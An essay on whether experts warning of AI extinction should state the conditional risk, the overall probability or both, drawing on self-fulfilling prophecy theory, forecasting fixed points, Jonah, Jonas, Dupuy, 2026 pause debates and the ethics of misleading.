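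Merton's main example is an invented bank that is sound in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Those who believe the rumour withdraw their money, and within two days the bank is ruined. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Afterwards, anyone who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right all along.

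Merton also gave a real example. Many white trade unionists believed that Black workers were natural strikebreakers, and kept them out of unions. Shut out of so many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose staff were on strike. As evidence that the belief had caused the behaviour, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions began to admit Black workers.

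In a footnote, Robert K. Merton named the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating one. If the radio forecasts a jam on the ring road, so many drivers may take another route that the jam never forms.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains the difference by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Hermits tend to make a forecast fail, while a crowd made up almost entirely of trackers can make a forecast come true even if it had no other basis.

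### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. For example, if someone predicts a high price for wheat, farmers who believe the forecast plant more, and the price falls.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about market prices, showed that a forecaster can still be right when the public reacts to her forecast, if she publishes a figure that already allows for that reaction. Such a figure is called a fixed point, because the outcome matches it even after it is published.

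A graph shows why a forecast that stays accurate after it is published should exist. The horizontal axis is the published probability, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the true probability that results from publishing it. The curve can't start below 0 or end above 1, so it starts on or above the diagonal line where the two probabilities are equal, and ends on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point is accurate.

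Here is an invented example for AI. Suppose superintelligence has a 0.9 chance of killing everyone if somebody builds it, and leave out every other way that AI could kill everyone. If nobody publishes a forecast, the chance that somebody builds it is 0.8, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If a trusted forecaster publishes an overall chance, governments and companies take fright, and the higher her figure, the more they do to stop anyone building it:

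chance of building = 0.8 − 0.6 × published overall chance

| Published overall chance | Chance of building | True overall chance | Chance if built |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.9 |

The forecaster's private figure of 0.72 is right until she publishes it, but publishing it lowers the true figure to about 0.33. If she then revises her forecast to 0.33, people relax and the true figure rises to 0.54. A forecast x stays true after she publishes it if x = 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.6x), so 1.54x = 0.72 and x is about 0.47.

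The conditional figure is 0.9 in every row. A forecaster who publishes only that figure may frighten governments just as much, but their reaction, even a lasting ban, can't prove her wrong.

Real conditional figures are somewhat less steady. A warning might lead builders to take more care, which would lower the chance that everyone dies if they go ahead. It might also scare off only the careful companies, which would raise that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares's long thesis sentence avoids most of these shifts because it specifies the builders' methods and understanding.

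The forecaster also has to know how people will react, including, as Palacio-Vera points out, how much they will believe her. A correct public forecast can therefore exist without anyone finding it. If people in the example reacted only half as strongly, the true figure would be about 0.59 after she published 0.47. When Hubinger posted his figure of more than 10%, he can hardly have known how many people would see it, let alone how they would react.

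A correct forecast may not exist if people's reaction to it changes abruptly. Suppose the chance of extinction is 72% without a ban, and governments ignore any forecast below 50% but impose a perfect ban at 50% or above. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any other is too high because the ban brings the true chance to zero. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

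Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around the jumps by letting the forecaster choose her forecast partly at random. Across many separate worlds with the 50% rule, she could publish 49% in about 68% of them and 50% in the rest. The catastrophe would then happen in 0.68 × 0.72, or about 49%, of the worlds, which matches her average forecast. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts without knowing the public's reaction in advance, by learning from many rounds of forecasts and outcomes. This could work for a hospital predicting heart disease, but not for human extinction, which can't be observed repeatedly.

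Perdomo also shows that a forecast can match outcomes perfectly and still be harmful to publish. In the AI example, publishing the accurate forecast of 0.47 leaves people in more danger than publishing the inaccurate 0.72. Publishing a forecast of 1 would cut the chance that the AI is built to 0.2 and the overall chance of doom to 0.18. A forecaster who wants people to survive therefore has a motive to exaggerate, whether or not exaggerating is honest.

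### Building it first

The example assumes that frightening forecasts make people hold back, but they can do the opposite. Merton describes two countries that each believe war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself, and the other sees every defensive step as preparation for an attack, until their expectation of war helps cause one.

AI companies could reason in the same way. The Spectator's writer guesses that the heads of these companies each think they alone can work out how to control a superintelligence, and tell themselves that somebody else will build one if they don't. The writer calls this a strong argument, but its strength depends on the forecast that somebody else will build one. Everyone who acts on that forecast makes it more likely to come true.

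Suppose the chance that somebody builds superintelligence is 0.5 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that companies speed up when they hear that a rival is likely to succeed:

chance of building = 0.5 + 0.4 × published chance of building

Publishing 0.5 raises the true figure to 0.7. The forecast that stays true after it is published is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If superintelligence is again 90% likely to kill everyone, publishing that forecast raises the overall chance that everyone is killed from 0.45 to 0.75, and the forecaster will seem to have judged the industry very well.

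A chief executive who believes that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence has no reason to build it first. To want to win the race, she must reject that conditional warning and believe that her own version would be safer than her competitors'. Someone who has heard only the unconditional claim that AI will probably kill everyone can more easily imagine that their own AI would be the exception.

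Predictions about policy can also be self-fulfilling. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told The Spectator in 2025 that he agreed with much of what Yudkowsky's supporters wanted, including an international body able to pause AI work. But he thought this was far outside what politicians would consider at the time, and said, "It's not going to happen." He may have been right, but if most people who would like a pause say this, politicians will hear little demand for one. Amodei's claim in November that a pause is infeasible has more influence, because he runs one of the companies that would have to agree to it.

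It is hard to tell whether such a prediction is self-fulfilling or would have been true anyway. Merton could compare what happened before and after some unions changed their policy. But to test whether a pause is feasible, governments and companies would have to seriously attempt one.

### Jonah and Jeremiah

The best-known self-defeating forecast of doom is in the Bible. God sends the prophet Jonah to the Assyrian city of Nineveh, where his whole message is "Forty days more, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" As YouVersion's *He Gave Us Prophets* observes, the message contains no "ifs".

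In the Book of Jonah, the people of Nineveh hear a prophecy that their city will be overthrown. They fast and put on sackcloth, and the king orders everyone to give up violence, on the chance that God will relent. God spares the city because of what they have done. Jonah is furious, and says he first ran away from delivering the prophecy because he knew God was merciful.

Many readers explain this with the eighteenth chapter of Jeremiah. After sending Jeremiah to watch a potter rework a spoiled pot, God tells him that if he announces the destruction of a nation and it turns from its evil, he will change his mind, and that he will also take back the good he promised a nation if it turns to evil. Hicks (2016) reads Jonah and Jeremiah together this way, and takes God's change of mind to be a real response to a new situation. On this reading, every announcement of doom against a nation has an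 unstated condition, and Jonah's message meant that Nineveh would fall if it didn't change.

Storms argues in *Did God Change His Mind about Judging the Ninevites?* that Jonah's prophecy must have been conditional from the start, because God would otherwise have had no reason to send a prophet. A scholar quoted on the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2025) adds that Jonah could have delivered a mere prediction from the safety of Israel. The same passage discusses the Hebrew verb for "overthrown", which can also mean "turned around". If Jonah's words allow that sense, they came true, because Nineveh did turn around.

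Not everyone agrees that God relents. Guillaume (2006), in *The End of Jonah is the Beginning of Wisdom*, notes that when God explains himself at the end of the book, he mentions Nineveh's 120,000 people and their animals but not their repentance. Most translators take God's last sentence as a question, "should I not be concerned about Nineveh?" The Hebrew has no question mark, and Guillaume defends reading the sentence as a statement that God will not spare the city. According to Yates (2016), scholars tend to date the book's final form to after the Jewish exile in Babylon. If so, its first readers would have known that Nineveh fell in 612 BC. But Guillaume's reading is hard to reconcile with the earlier verse in which God changes his mind and does not destroy the city.

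Biblical writers disagreed about whether an unfulfilled prophecy discredits the prophet. In Deuteronomy, a prophet whose prediction doesn't come true wasn't speaking for God. In Jeremiah 26, however, priests want Jeremiah put to death for predicting the ruin of Jerusalem, and some elders defend him by citing an unfulfilled prophecy that they regard as a success. They say that Micah foretold the same ruin a century earlier, King Hezekiah listened, and God relented.

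Jonah's message was closer to a threat than a warning, because the God who sent it would also have destroyed the city and could choose not to. Someone who forecasts death from superintelligence can't stop a superintelligence that turns against people, so the time to respond is before anyone builds one.

### Hans Jonas

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the elders' argument without relying on God. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he argued that modern technology had made human action so far-reaching that people had a new duty to foresee its effects on future generations. But the same technology makes those effects too complicated to foresee. Jonas advised giving more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one when humanity's survival is at stake. He also thought that people discover what they value by imagining its loss,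 which he called the heuristics of fear.

Hans Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," in a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes. He thought it would be deeply unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well, since having been wrong might be to their credit.

Jonas's defence is fair to a forecaster whose warning people heeded, but one who was wrong from the start could use it too. A man who predicts every year that the local dam will burst can say every year that his warnings saved the town. To judge his claim, we have to ask whether anyone acted on the warning, and whether the dam would have burst if they hadn't. If the engineers reinforced the dam after reading his report, and later found a deep crack in the old concrete, he deserves the town's thanks. Both questions are about the conditional claim that the dam will burst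 unless someone acts, so the defence works best for a forecaster who stated that condition to begin with.

### Dupuy's fixed future

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who has taught at the École Polytechnique and Stanford, thinks the more basic problem for prophets of doom is that nobody believes them. He calls his solution "enlightened doomsaying" and developed it in a 2002 French book, with climate change, nuclear weapons and new technologies in mind. An English version, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, followed in 2022.

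Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* starts from a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of warning of a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses in sackcloth and ashes, as if someone in his family had died. A crowd asks him who is dead. He replies that they are, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and says, "Let me help you build an ark, so that it may become false."

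Dupuy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often know that a catastrophe is coming and still do nothing. Scientists made the danger of global warming public decades ago. So what stops us is not a lack of knowledge, as the precautionary principle suggests when it asks governments not to let scientific uncertainty delay protective measures.
2. What stops us is that we don't believe what we know. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible.
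3. We don't believe it because we picture the future as a tree with many branches, none of them real until it happens. An unreal catastrophe gives us nothing to fear, and there always seems to be a branch on which we escape.
4. Successful prevention makes this worse. If people avert a catastrophe, it never becomes real, so their efforts look pointless afterwards.
5. To act in time, we should therefore think of the future as being as fixed as the past, imagine ourselves living after the catastrophe, and look back at the present from there.
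6. In this way of thinking, which Dupuy calls "projected time", the future depends on what people do now, and what they do now depends on the future they expect. A forecast has to be consistent with both, so it must be a fixed point.

His best example of the sixth step is hopeful. After the Second World War, French planners under Pierre Massé tried to describe a future economy that was attractive enough for people to want and believable enough for them to act on, so that their actions would make it come true.

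Dupuy wants to do the same with a picture of the future that people would hate, and he sees the difficulty. If the picture leads people to prevent the catastrophe, then the catastrophe was never their fixed future. In the AI example, people's reaction to a forecast of certain doom would have made it false, and the only forecast that stayed true was 0.47.

The second objection is that if we believe the future is fixed, we have no reason to act. Ancient critics of the Stoics made a similar argument about illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated to die, a doctor can't help, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor. His reply works when the fated outcome is a good one that comes about through your own efforts, as in Massé's planning. It doesn't help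 if everyone is fated to die, because then every effort to prevent this is fated to fail.

Dupuy has two replies. The first, which *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) reconstructs in detail, is to leave the date of the catastrophe open. People then regard the disaster as certain to come eventually, but they can put it off only as long as they stay on guard. In Dupuy's words, if we don't recklessly tempt fate, "there is a chance that it will forget about us".

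His second reply is to add "barring an accident" to the forecast. People should picture a future terrible and credible enough to make them prevent it, except for a very small probability, ε (epsilon), that their efforts fail. Dupuy claims that prevention works with probability 1 − ε because there is a probability ε that it won't. If ε were zero, there would be no catastrophe in the future to frighten anyone. Nuclear deterrence, for example, would frighten nobody if everyone knew that the missiles could never be launched. In Dupuy's account, the fixed future contains both the catastrophe and its absence, much as a particle in quantum mechanics can be in two states at once. He insists that ε is not the chance of taking a bad branch, since projected time has no branches.

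The second reply does give people a reason to act, but only because it no longer treats the catastrophe as certain. Anyone who thinks people will prevent it with probability 1 − ε thinks they will almost certainly be fine, which is the comfortable belief Dupuy wanted to remove. Without the comparison to quantum mechanics, his maxim resembles Jonas's, that people should describe the disaster vividly enough to avert it. The carpenter in the parable doesn't seem to believe in a fixed future either. He offers to help with the ark because he thinks Noah's prediction of everyone's death can still become false. The people of Nineveh understood Jonah in the same way.

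Dupuy might not mind this much, because by his own standard a theory of time only has to be consistent and useful. But the usefulness of his theory is doubtful. He doesn't offer a political programme, and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas worries that people who see how hard Dupuy's ideas are to put into practice might do nothing and hope for luck. The experiment in which hopeful messages about AI raised support for regulation most gives little reason to think that certain doom would motivate people, though it didn't test Dupuy's idea.

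His approach also requires people to share one picture of the future so that they can coordinate. *Diabolical Diagramming* objects that companies profiting from fossil fuels don't want to share it. The paper retells the writer Douglas Rushkoff's story about five wealthy men who asked him how to stay in control of their guards after society collapses. The men apparently believed in the catastrophe, but planned to survive it rather than prevent it.

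## Which form is honest when people disagree about what developers will do

Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone has to decide whether to state the conditional warning, the overall chance, or both. The choice matters mainly because people disagree a great deal, and for different reasons, about whether anyone will build it, so listeners can't reliably work out one claim from the other.

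In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity could survive into four kinds. In two of them, nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI, either because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, somebody builds it and people survive, either because the AI's goals are harmless or because people can find and disable any system whose goals aren't. Someone who expects scientific obstacles or a ban can therefore accept the conditional warning and still feel safe. So might someone who trusts the companies to stop when they see that something is wrong.

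### Can companies build it soon?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, thinks AI is as likely as not to be doing all AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Cal Newport, however, doubts that today's AI agents can become superintelligent on their own, and Ian Leslie was unconvinced that superintelligence is imminent.

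Doubters argue that making language models bigger won't teach them to plan, and that developers are running out of human writing to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for the next few decades, but hardly for the thousands of years they have in mind. Kokotajlo says that people have predicted for years that progress was about to stop, and that AI got past each obstacle they named within a couple of years. He thinks the most plausible remaining obstacle is that AI needs many more examples than a person does to learn a new task, but that this matters little for AI research, where a company can generate huge amounts of data and easily see which experiments worked.

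Events in 2026 have mostly favoured him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and two days later announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But superintelligence in MIRI's sense would also have to excel at strategy, where nobody can check an answer as quickly as a proof. A doubter can therefore still disagree, but has a much weaker case than a year ago.

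### Would companies stop at a warning sign?

Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company went further, pausing some work and slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its own rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former board member, who took this as a positive sign. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the pause.

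Anthropic said a few days before OpenAI's announcement that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It once promised to stop training if its models reached a certain level of capability and it couldn't be certain they were safe. It has dropped that promise, and an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

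Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its close competitors can already make such an argument, it will wait until its precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation people worry about most. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

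Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The record so far supports him on short pauses over particular problems, but it gives little reason to expect a company to stop for years while its rivals continue. The companies say they couldn't do this.

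### Would governments stop them?

In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, prints their text and endorses it. Anthropic had made a similar request in June. Quartz (2026) reports that its co-founder Jack Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. According to To Vima, the company said that a pause would make sense only if others widely respected it, which would require a way of checking.

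On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and others presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Members of the New York State Assembly (2026) instead asked the companies to negotiate a slowdown among themselves, with outside verification, because they thought AI was likely to move faster than governments could.

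The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took the opposite view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei also thinks a pause is infeasible. Cappelen and colleagues explain why a ban would be hard even among people who accept the danger. Every country would have to agree to it, each would gain by breaking it, and it would have to hold for as long as anyone knew how to build the technology.

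Kokotajlo answers Bessent that Chinese progress depends largely on copying American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Unlike *AI 2027*, his group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, includes a verified deal between the two countries that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo became more hopeful after the employees' letter. In 2025, Arnold called a global pause extremely difficult, but had heard no real argument that it was less possible than Donald Trump winning the presidency and doing what he then did.

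Bessent's remark is partly a forecast and partly a decision, since he belongs to one of the two governments whose choice he is predicting. That makes him well informed, but it also means his forecast could change if he changed his mind.

### The size of what goes unsaid

Suppose an alignment researcher thinks there is a 0.9 chance that somebody will build superintelligence with something like current methods in the next 20 years, and a 0.95 chance that everyone dies if somebody does. Leaving out other dangers from AI, her overall probability that AI kills everyone is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

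She gives a shopkeeper only the conditional warning, and he accepts her 0.95. But he assumes that governments will step in, so he puts the chance of building at 0.2 and the overall chance that everyone dies at 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. He expects to survive even though he believes her warning, while she expects him to die.

Suppose a teacher shares the researcher's view of politics but only half believes her about the technology. The teacher's overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, much closer to the researcher's than the shopkeeper's is. The researcher could spend her whole career proving that superintelligence would be deadly and still leave the largest part of her disagreement with the public unresolved.

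The shopkeeper may be right, but she may still have done something wrong by letting him leave with the figure 0.19 in mind.

### Lying and misleading

The philosopher Jennifer Saul roughly defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to lead the audience into a false belief. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, Saul (2021) gives the examples of an impostor who lies by saying "I'm an expert on statistics" and another who misleads by truthfully mentioning having appeared on a United Nations statistical panel. Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", about Monica Lewinsky, would be true but misleading if the relationship was over when he said it, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* explains.

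Many people feel misleading is less bad than lying. Philosophers test this with the case of a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor knows he was killed the day before. Many people would rather the doctor said "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true, than "He's fine", which is a lie.

Saul argued in 2012 that misleading isn't generally better than lying. According to Webber (2023), her reasons are that liars and misleaders can have the same intention and cause the same harm, and that both use the ordinary rules of conversation. Webber disagrees and thinks lying is usually worse. The philosopher Clea Rees thinks misleading is usually worse, because misleaders abuse the listener's trust in what they imply as well as in what they say.

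The researcher didn't lie to the shopkeeper, because she believes the conditional warning. She also didn't deliberately mislead him if she used "if" only because she wants people to stop anyone from building superintelligence. But listeners tend to take "if" as a sign that the speaker is unsure about the condition. If she chose the word so that he would think she was hopeful, she misled him, and on Saul's view the truth of what she said doesn't excuse her.

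Saul allows some exceptions, such as testimony in court, according to Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*. One plausible reason is that a lawyer can ask a follow-up question. If so, a conditional claim is less troubling in an interview than on a book cover, because the interviewer can ask whether developers will build the AI.

People can also mislead by understating a danger. The employees' letter mentions a need to "address emerging risks". Soares complained that readers would think of AI breaking into companies, while many signatories meant AI wiping out humanity. Thezvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous, and defends it because it let people with different fears sign the same text. That is a fair defence of a joint statement, which can contain only what every signatory accepts. It wouldn't excuse a signatory who expects extinction but talks only about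 hacking when a reporter asks what she meant by "emerging risks".

### The case for stating only the conditional

The argument for saying "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and no more has three premises:

1. Experts should tell the public what their expertise supports.
2. An alignment researcher knows about AI systems. She has no special knowledge of what presidents and chief executives will decide.
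3. Her listeners help to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, and a forecast of their own decision doesn't help them to make it.

The premise about expertise is only half true. How soon companies *could* build superintelligence is a technical question, and a researcher who has worked at one of them, as Coxon had, knows more than most voters about whether that company would stop. Her knowledge of what superintelligence would do is also much less secure than a climate scientist's knowledge of carbon dioxide. If she should state only what she can establish, she might have to drop the 0.95 as well.

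The premise about listeners fits a senator better than a shopkeeper, whose vote will hardly change anything and who has to plan around whatever others decide. A defender of the conditional form could reply that the shopkeeper can read the newspapers and form his own view of politics. That's a good reason to put the conditional claim first, but not to withhold the unconditional one from someone who asks.

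### The case for stating the overall chance

The rival argument starts from what people want to know:

1. Most listeners want to know how much danger they are in, and only the overall chance tells them.
2. When they hear "if", they tend to think the speaker has real doubts about the condition.
3. A speaker who is nearly certain that somebody will build superintelligence therefore misleads them by saying only "if".

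A doctor who knows that a patient's biopsy is positive shouldn't say "If you have cancer, you'll need surgery." She can say it while she is waiting for the result, even if she expects bad news, as long as she doesn't hide that she expects it. A researcher who gives the condition a probability of 0.9 is somewhere between these two cases. Her listeners would be right to conclude from an "if" that she is unsure, but wrong to conclude that she is hopeful. At 0.99 the objection to a bare "if" would be very strong.

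However, giving only the overall chance also misleads. If the shopkeeper hears "AI will probably kill everyone", he will disagree because he expects a ban. He may then dismiss everything the speaker says, including the conditional warning, which he would have accepted and which is the best reason for the ban he is counting on. If he does believe her, he is trusting her guess about diplomacy because she knows about neural networks.

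A speaker can avoid this by explaining how she reached the number, but then she is no longer stating only the overall chance.

### The case for stating both

1. The chance if built and the chance of building rest on different evidence, and an alignment researcher's evidence is better for the chance if built.
2. People need the chance if built to judge what governments should do, and the overall chance to plan their own lives.
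3. If she says which judgement is weaker, a listener who knows more about politics can replace it with his own.

The researcher might say: "If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, I'm about 95% sure it will kill everyone. I expect somebody to build it within 20 years, but that's a guess about politics, and I could believe anything from 50% to 95%." Her overall estimate would then be between about 48% and 90%. The shopkeeper could see that they disagree about what governments will do, not about AI.

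Kokotajlo comes close to this. Besides the 5 to 20% chance of a deal, he cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with one, so futures with a deal add only about 1 to 3 percentage points to his overall risk estimate. Almost all of the rest comes from futures without a deal, in which he thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people.

There are three serious objections. One is that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Arnold quotes Neel Nanda, who refused to give an interviewer his P(doom) because he wasn't confident in it and thought the habit of asking for such figures makes them seem more important than they are. Arnold recommends giving a range, which is better than a word like "probably" because people use such words differently.

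A more practical worry is that reporters will quote the outcome without the condition. The speaker can't prevent this, but she can put both in one short sentence, so that a reporter would have to cut the sentence to leave out the condition.

Finally, a speaker could call her forecast "just a guess" to avoid blame if it's wrong. Giving a range limits this too. If she says 50% to 95%, and governments soon agree on a treaty that proves easy to enforce, she was badly wrong about politics and people should remember it.

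I think these objections affect how a speaker should state the two claims, but none is a reason to leave one out if she has time for both.

### Announcing certain doom for its effect

Jonas and Dupuy, in different ways, recommend frightening forecasts because such forecasts might prevent the disaster. Stephen Schneider, the climatologist who wanted probabilities for emissions scenarios, described the temptation to frighten people in a 1989 interview with the magazine Discover. He said scientists have to include all their doubts, "the ifs, ands, and buts". But they also want to make the world better, and for that they need public support. To win it, he said, they have to get news coverage, offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both." His critics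 often quoted the passage without its last sentence, which misled their readers.

Suppose the researcher, who puts the overall chance at 0.855, tells a crowd that they are certain to die. By Saul's definition this is a lie, because she knows it isn't certain. "We're all going to die" is less clear-cut, since people say "it's going to rain" when they are 85% sure. But if she says it to make people act, and expects that they will, she must believe that saying it makes it less likely to come true.

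The unconditional claim can still be honest if the audience hears an unspoken "unless", as the people of Nineveh and Noah's carpenter did. But an audience that believes doom is certain won't know that the researcher sees a 14.5% chance of survival, and so will see no reason to act. Once a journalist finds out her real figure, people will also wonder whether she exaggerated the 0.95.

### Four listeners

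The same researcher, with the same beliefs, now has to answer four people.

**A legislator drafting a law** asks what the danger is.

- Conditional only: "If any company builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone."
- Overall chance only: "There's about an 85% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next 20 years."
- Both: "If any company builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Unless governments stop them, I expect one of them to do it within 20 years, though you know more about governments than I do."

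The overall chance that AI will kill everyone is the least useful answer because it doesn't say what to prohibit and includes the researcher's guess about how legislators will vote. The conditional claim identifies what to prohibit, and its wording affects how a ban is drafted. If it says "with methods like today's," it supports a ban that can end when the methods improve, while a permanent ban like Sanders's needs a stronger premise. More than 50,000 people endorsed a temporary prohibition in 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, they wanted it to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that companies could build superintelligence safely.

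But the conditional alone gives the legislator no reason to hurry, while the answer with both claims does. The words "unless governments stop them" matter because the researcher's 0.9 chance of building already allows for governments succeeding. If she gives them a one-in-ten chance and thinks somebody will certainly build it otherwise, the chance of building without a ban is 1, which is the figure the legislator needs. A law in one country might lower the chance of building to 0.7 and the overall chance that AI kills everyone to about 0.67. A treaty that lowered the chance of building to 0.2 would lower the overall chance to 0.19. Scher and colleagues therefore want a coalition led by the United States and China, with checks that don't depend on trust.

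**A 47-year-old deciding whether to save for retirement** asks whether there's any point.

- Conditional only: "If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, you won't need a pension."
- Overall chance only: "There's about an 85% chance that you won't live to spend it."
- Both: "I think there's about an 85% chance that you won't live to spend it, but that depends on my guess that nobody will stop the companies. If you think governments probably will, keep saving."

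The saver needs an overall chance, as Soares did, so the conditional alone is nearly useless to him. That overall chance should be his own estimate. If he shares the shopkeeper's 19%, the risk is like earning about one percentage point less on his savings each year for 20 years, which is no reason to stop saving. If he shares the researcher's 85.5%, it is like losing about nine points a year, more than most pensions earn. The researcher should tell him that his decision depends almost entirely on the chance that developers build the AI, which is the number she knows least about.

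**A teenager** asks, "Will we die?"

- Conditional only: "If somebody builds superintelligence the way companies build AI now, then yes, I think we would."
- Overall chance only: "Probably. I'd say 85%."
- Both: "I'm afraid we might. I think superintelligence would kill us if companies built it the way they build AI now, and I think they'll probably try. But people can still stop them, and I'm not good at predicting people. Plenty of experts think I'm too worried about the AI as well."

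The teenager has asked what will happen, and the conditional answer doesn't tell her. If the researcher gives it to comfort her, it is a kind half-truth like the doctor's, but this listener has a life to plan and will probably ask next whether anyone is going to build the AI. If the researcher says only "85%", that answers her question but presents one adult's estimate as a fact about the world. Soares himself, criticizing the employees' letter, described experts as split between those who see a 2 to 20% chance of AI destroying civilization and those who see more than 90%. An honest answer to a child should mention that split.

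She may also need to hear how to live with the answer. Gioino reports that Soares brought up C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on the atomic bomb, in which Lewis hoped that people would be playing tennis, not cowering, if the bomb fell. Soares added that they could also be lobbying their governments for treaties.

**An editor** wants a headline of eight words.

- Conditional only: "Building superintelligence would kill us all, researcher warns"
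- Overall chance only: "AI will probably kill us all, researcher warns"
- Both: "Superintelligence likely, and would kill everyone, researcher warns"

None of these headlines has room for "with methods like today's". The one with both claims also can't mark the forecast as the weaker claim, so it makes the researcher sound as expert on politics as on AI. "AI will probably kill us all" could make readers think of the chatbot on their phones. Some readers will also take the conditional headline to mean that nobody is likely to build superintelligence, but the editor can correct that in the line underneath: "She expects a company to try within 20 years unless governments step in." Correcting the headline about AI in general would take a line saying that the researcher meant a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and many readers would have moved on before reading it.
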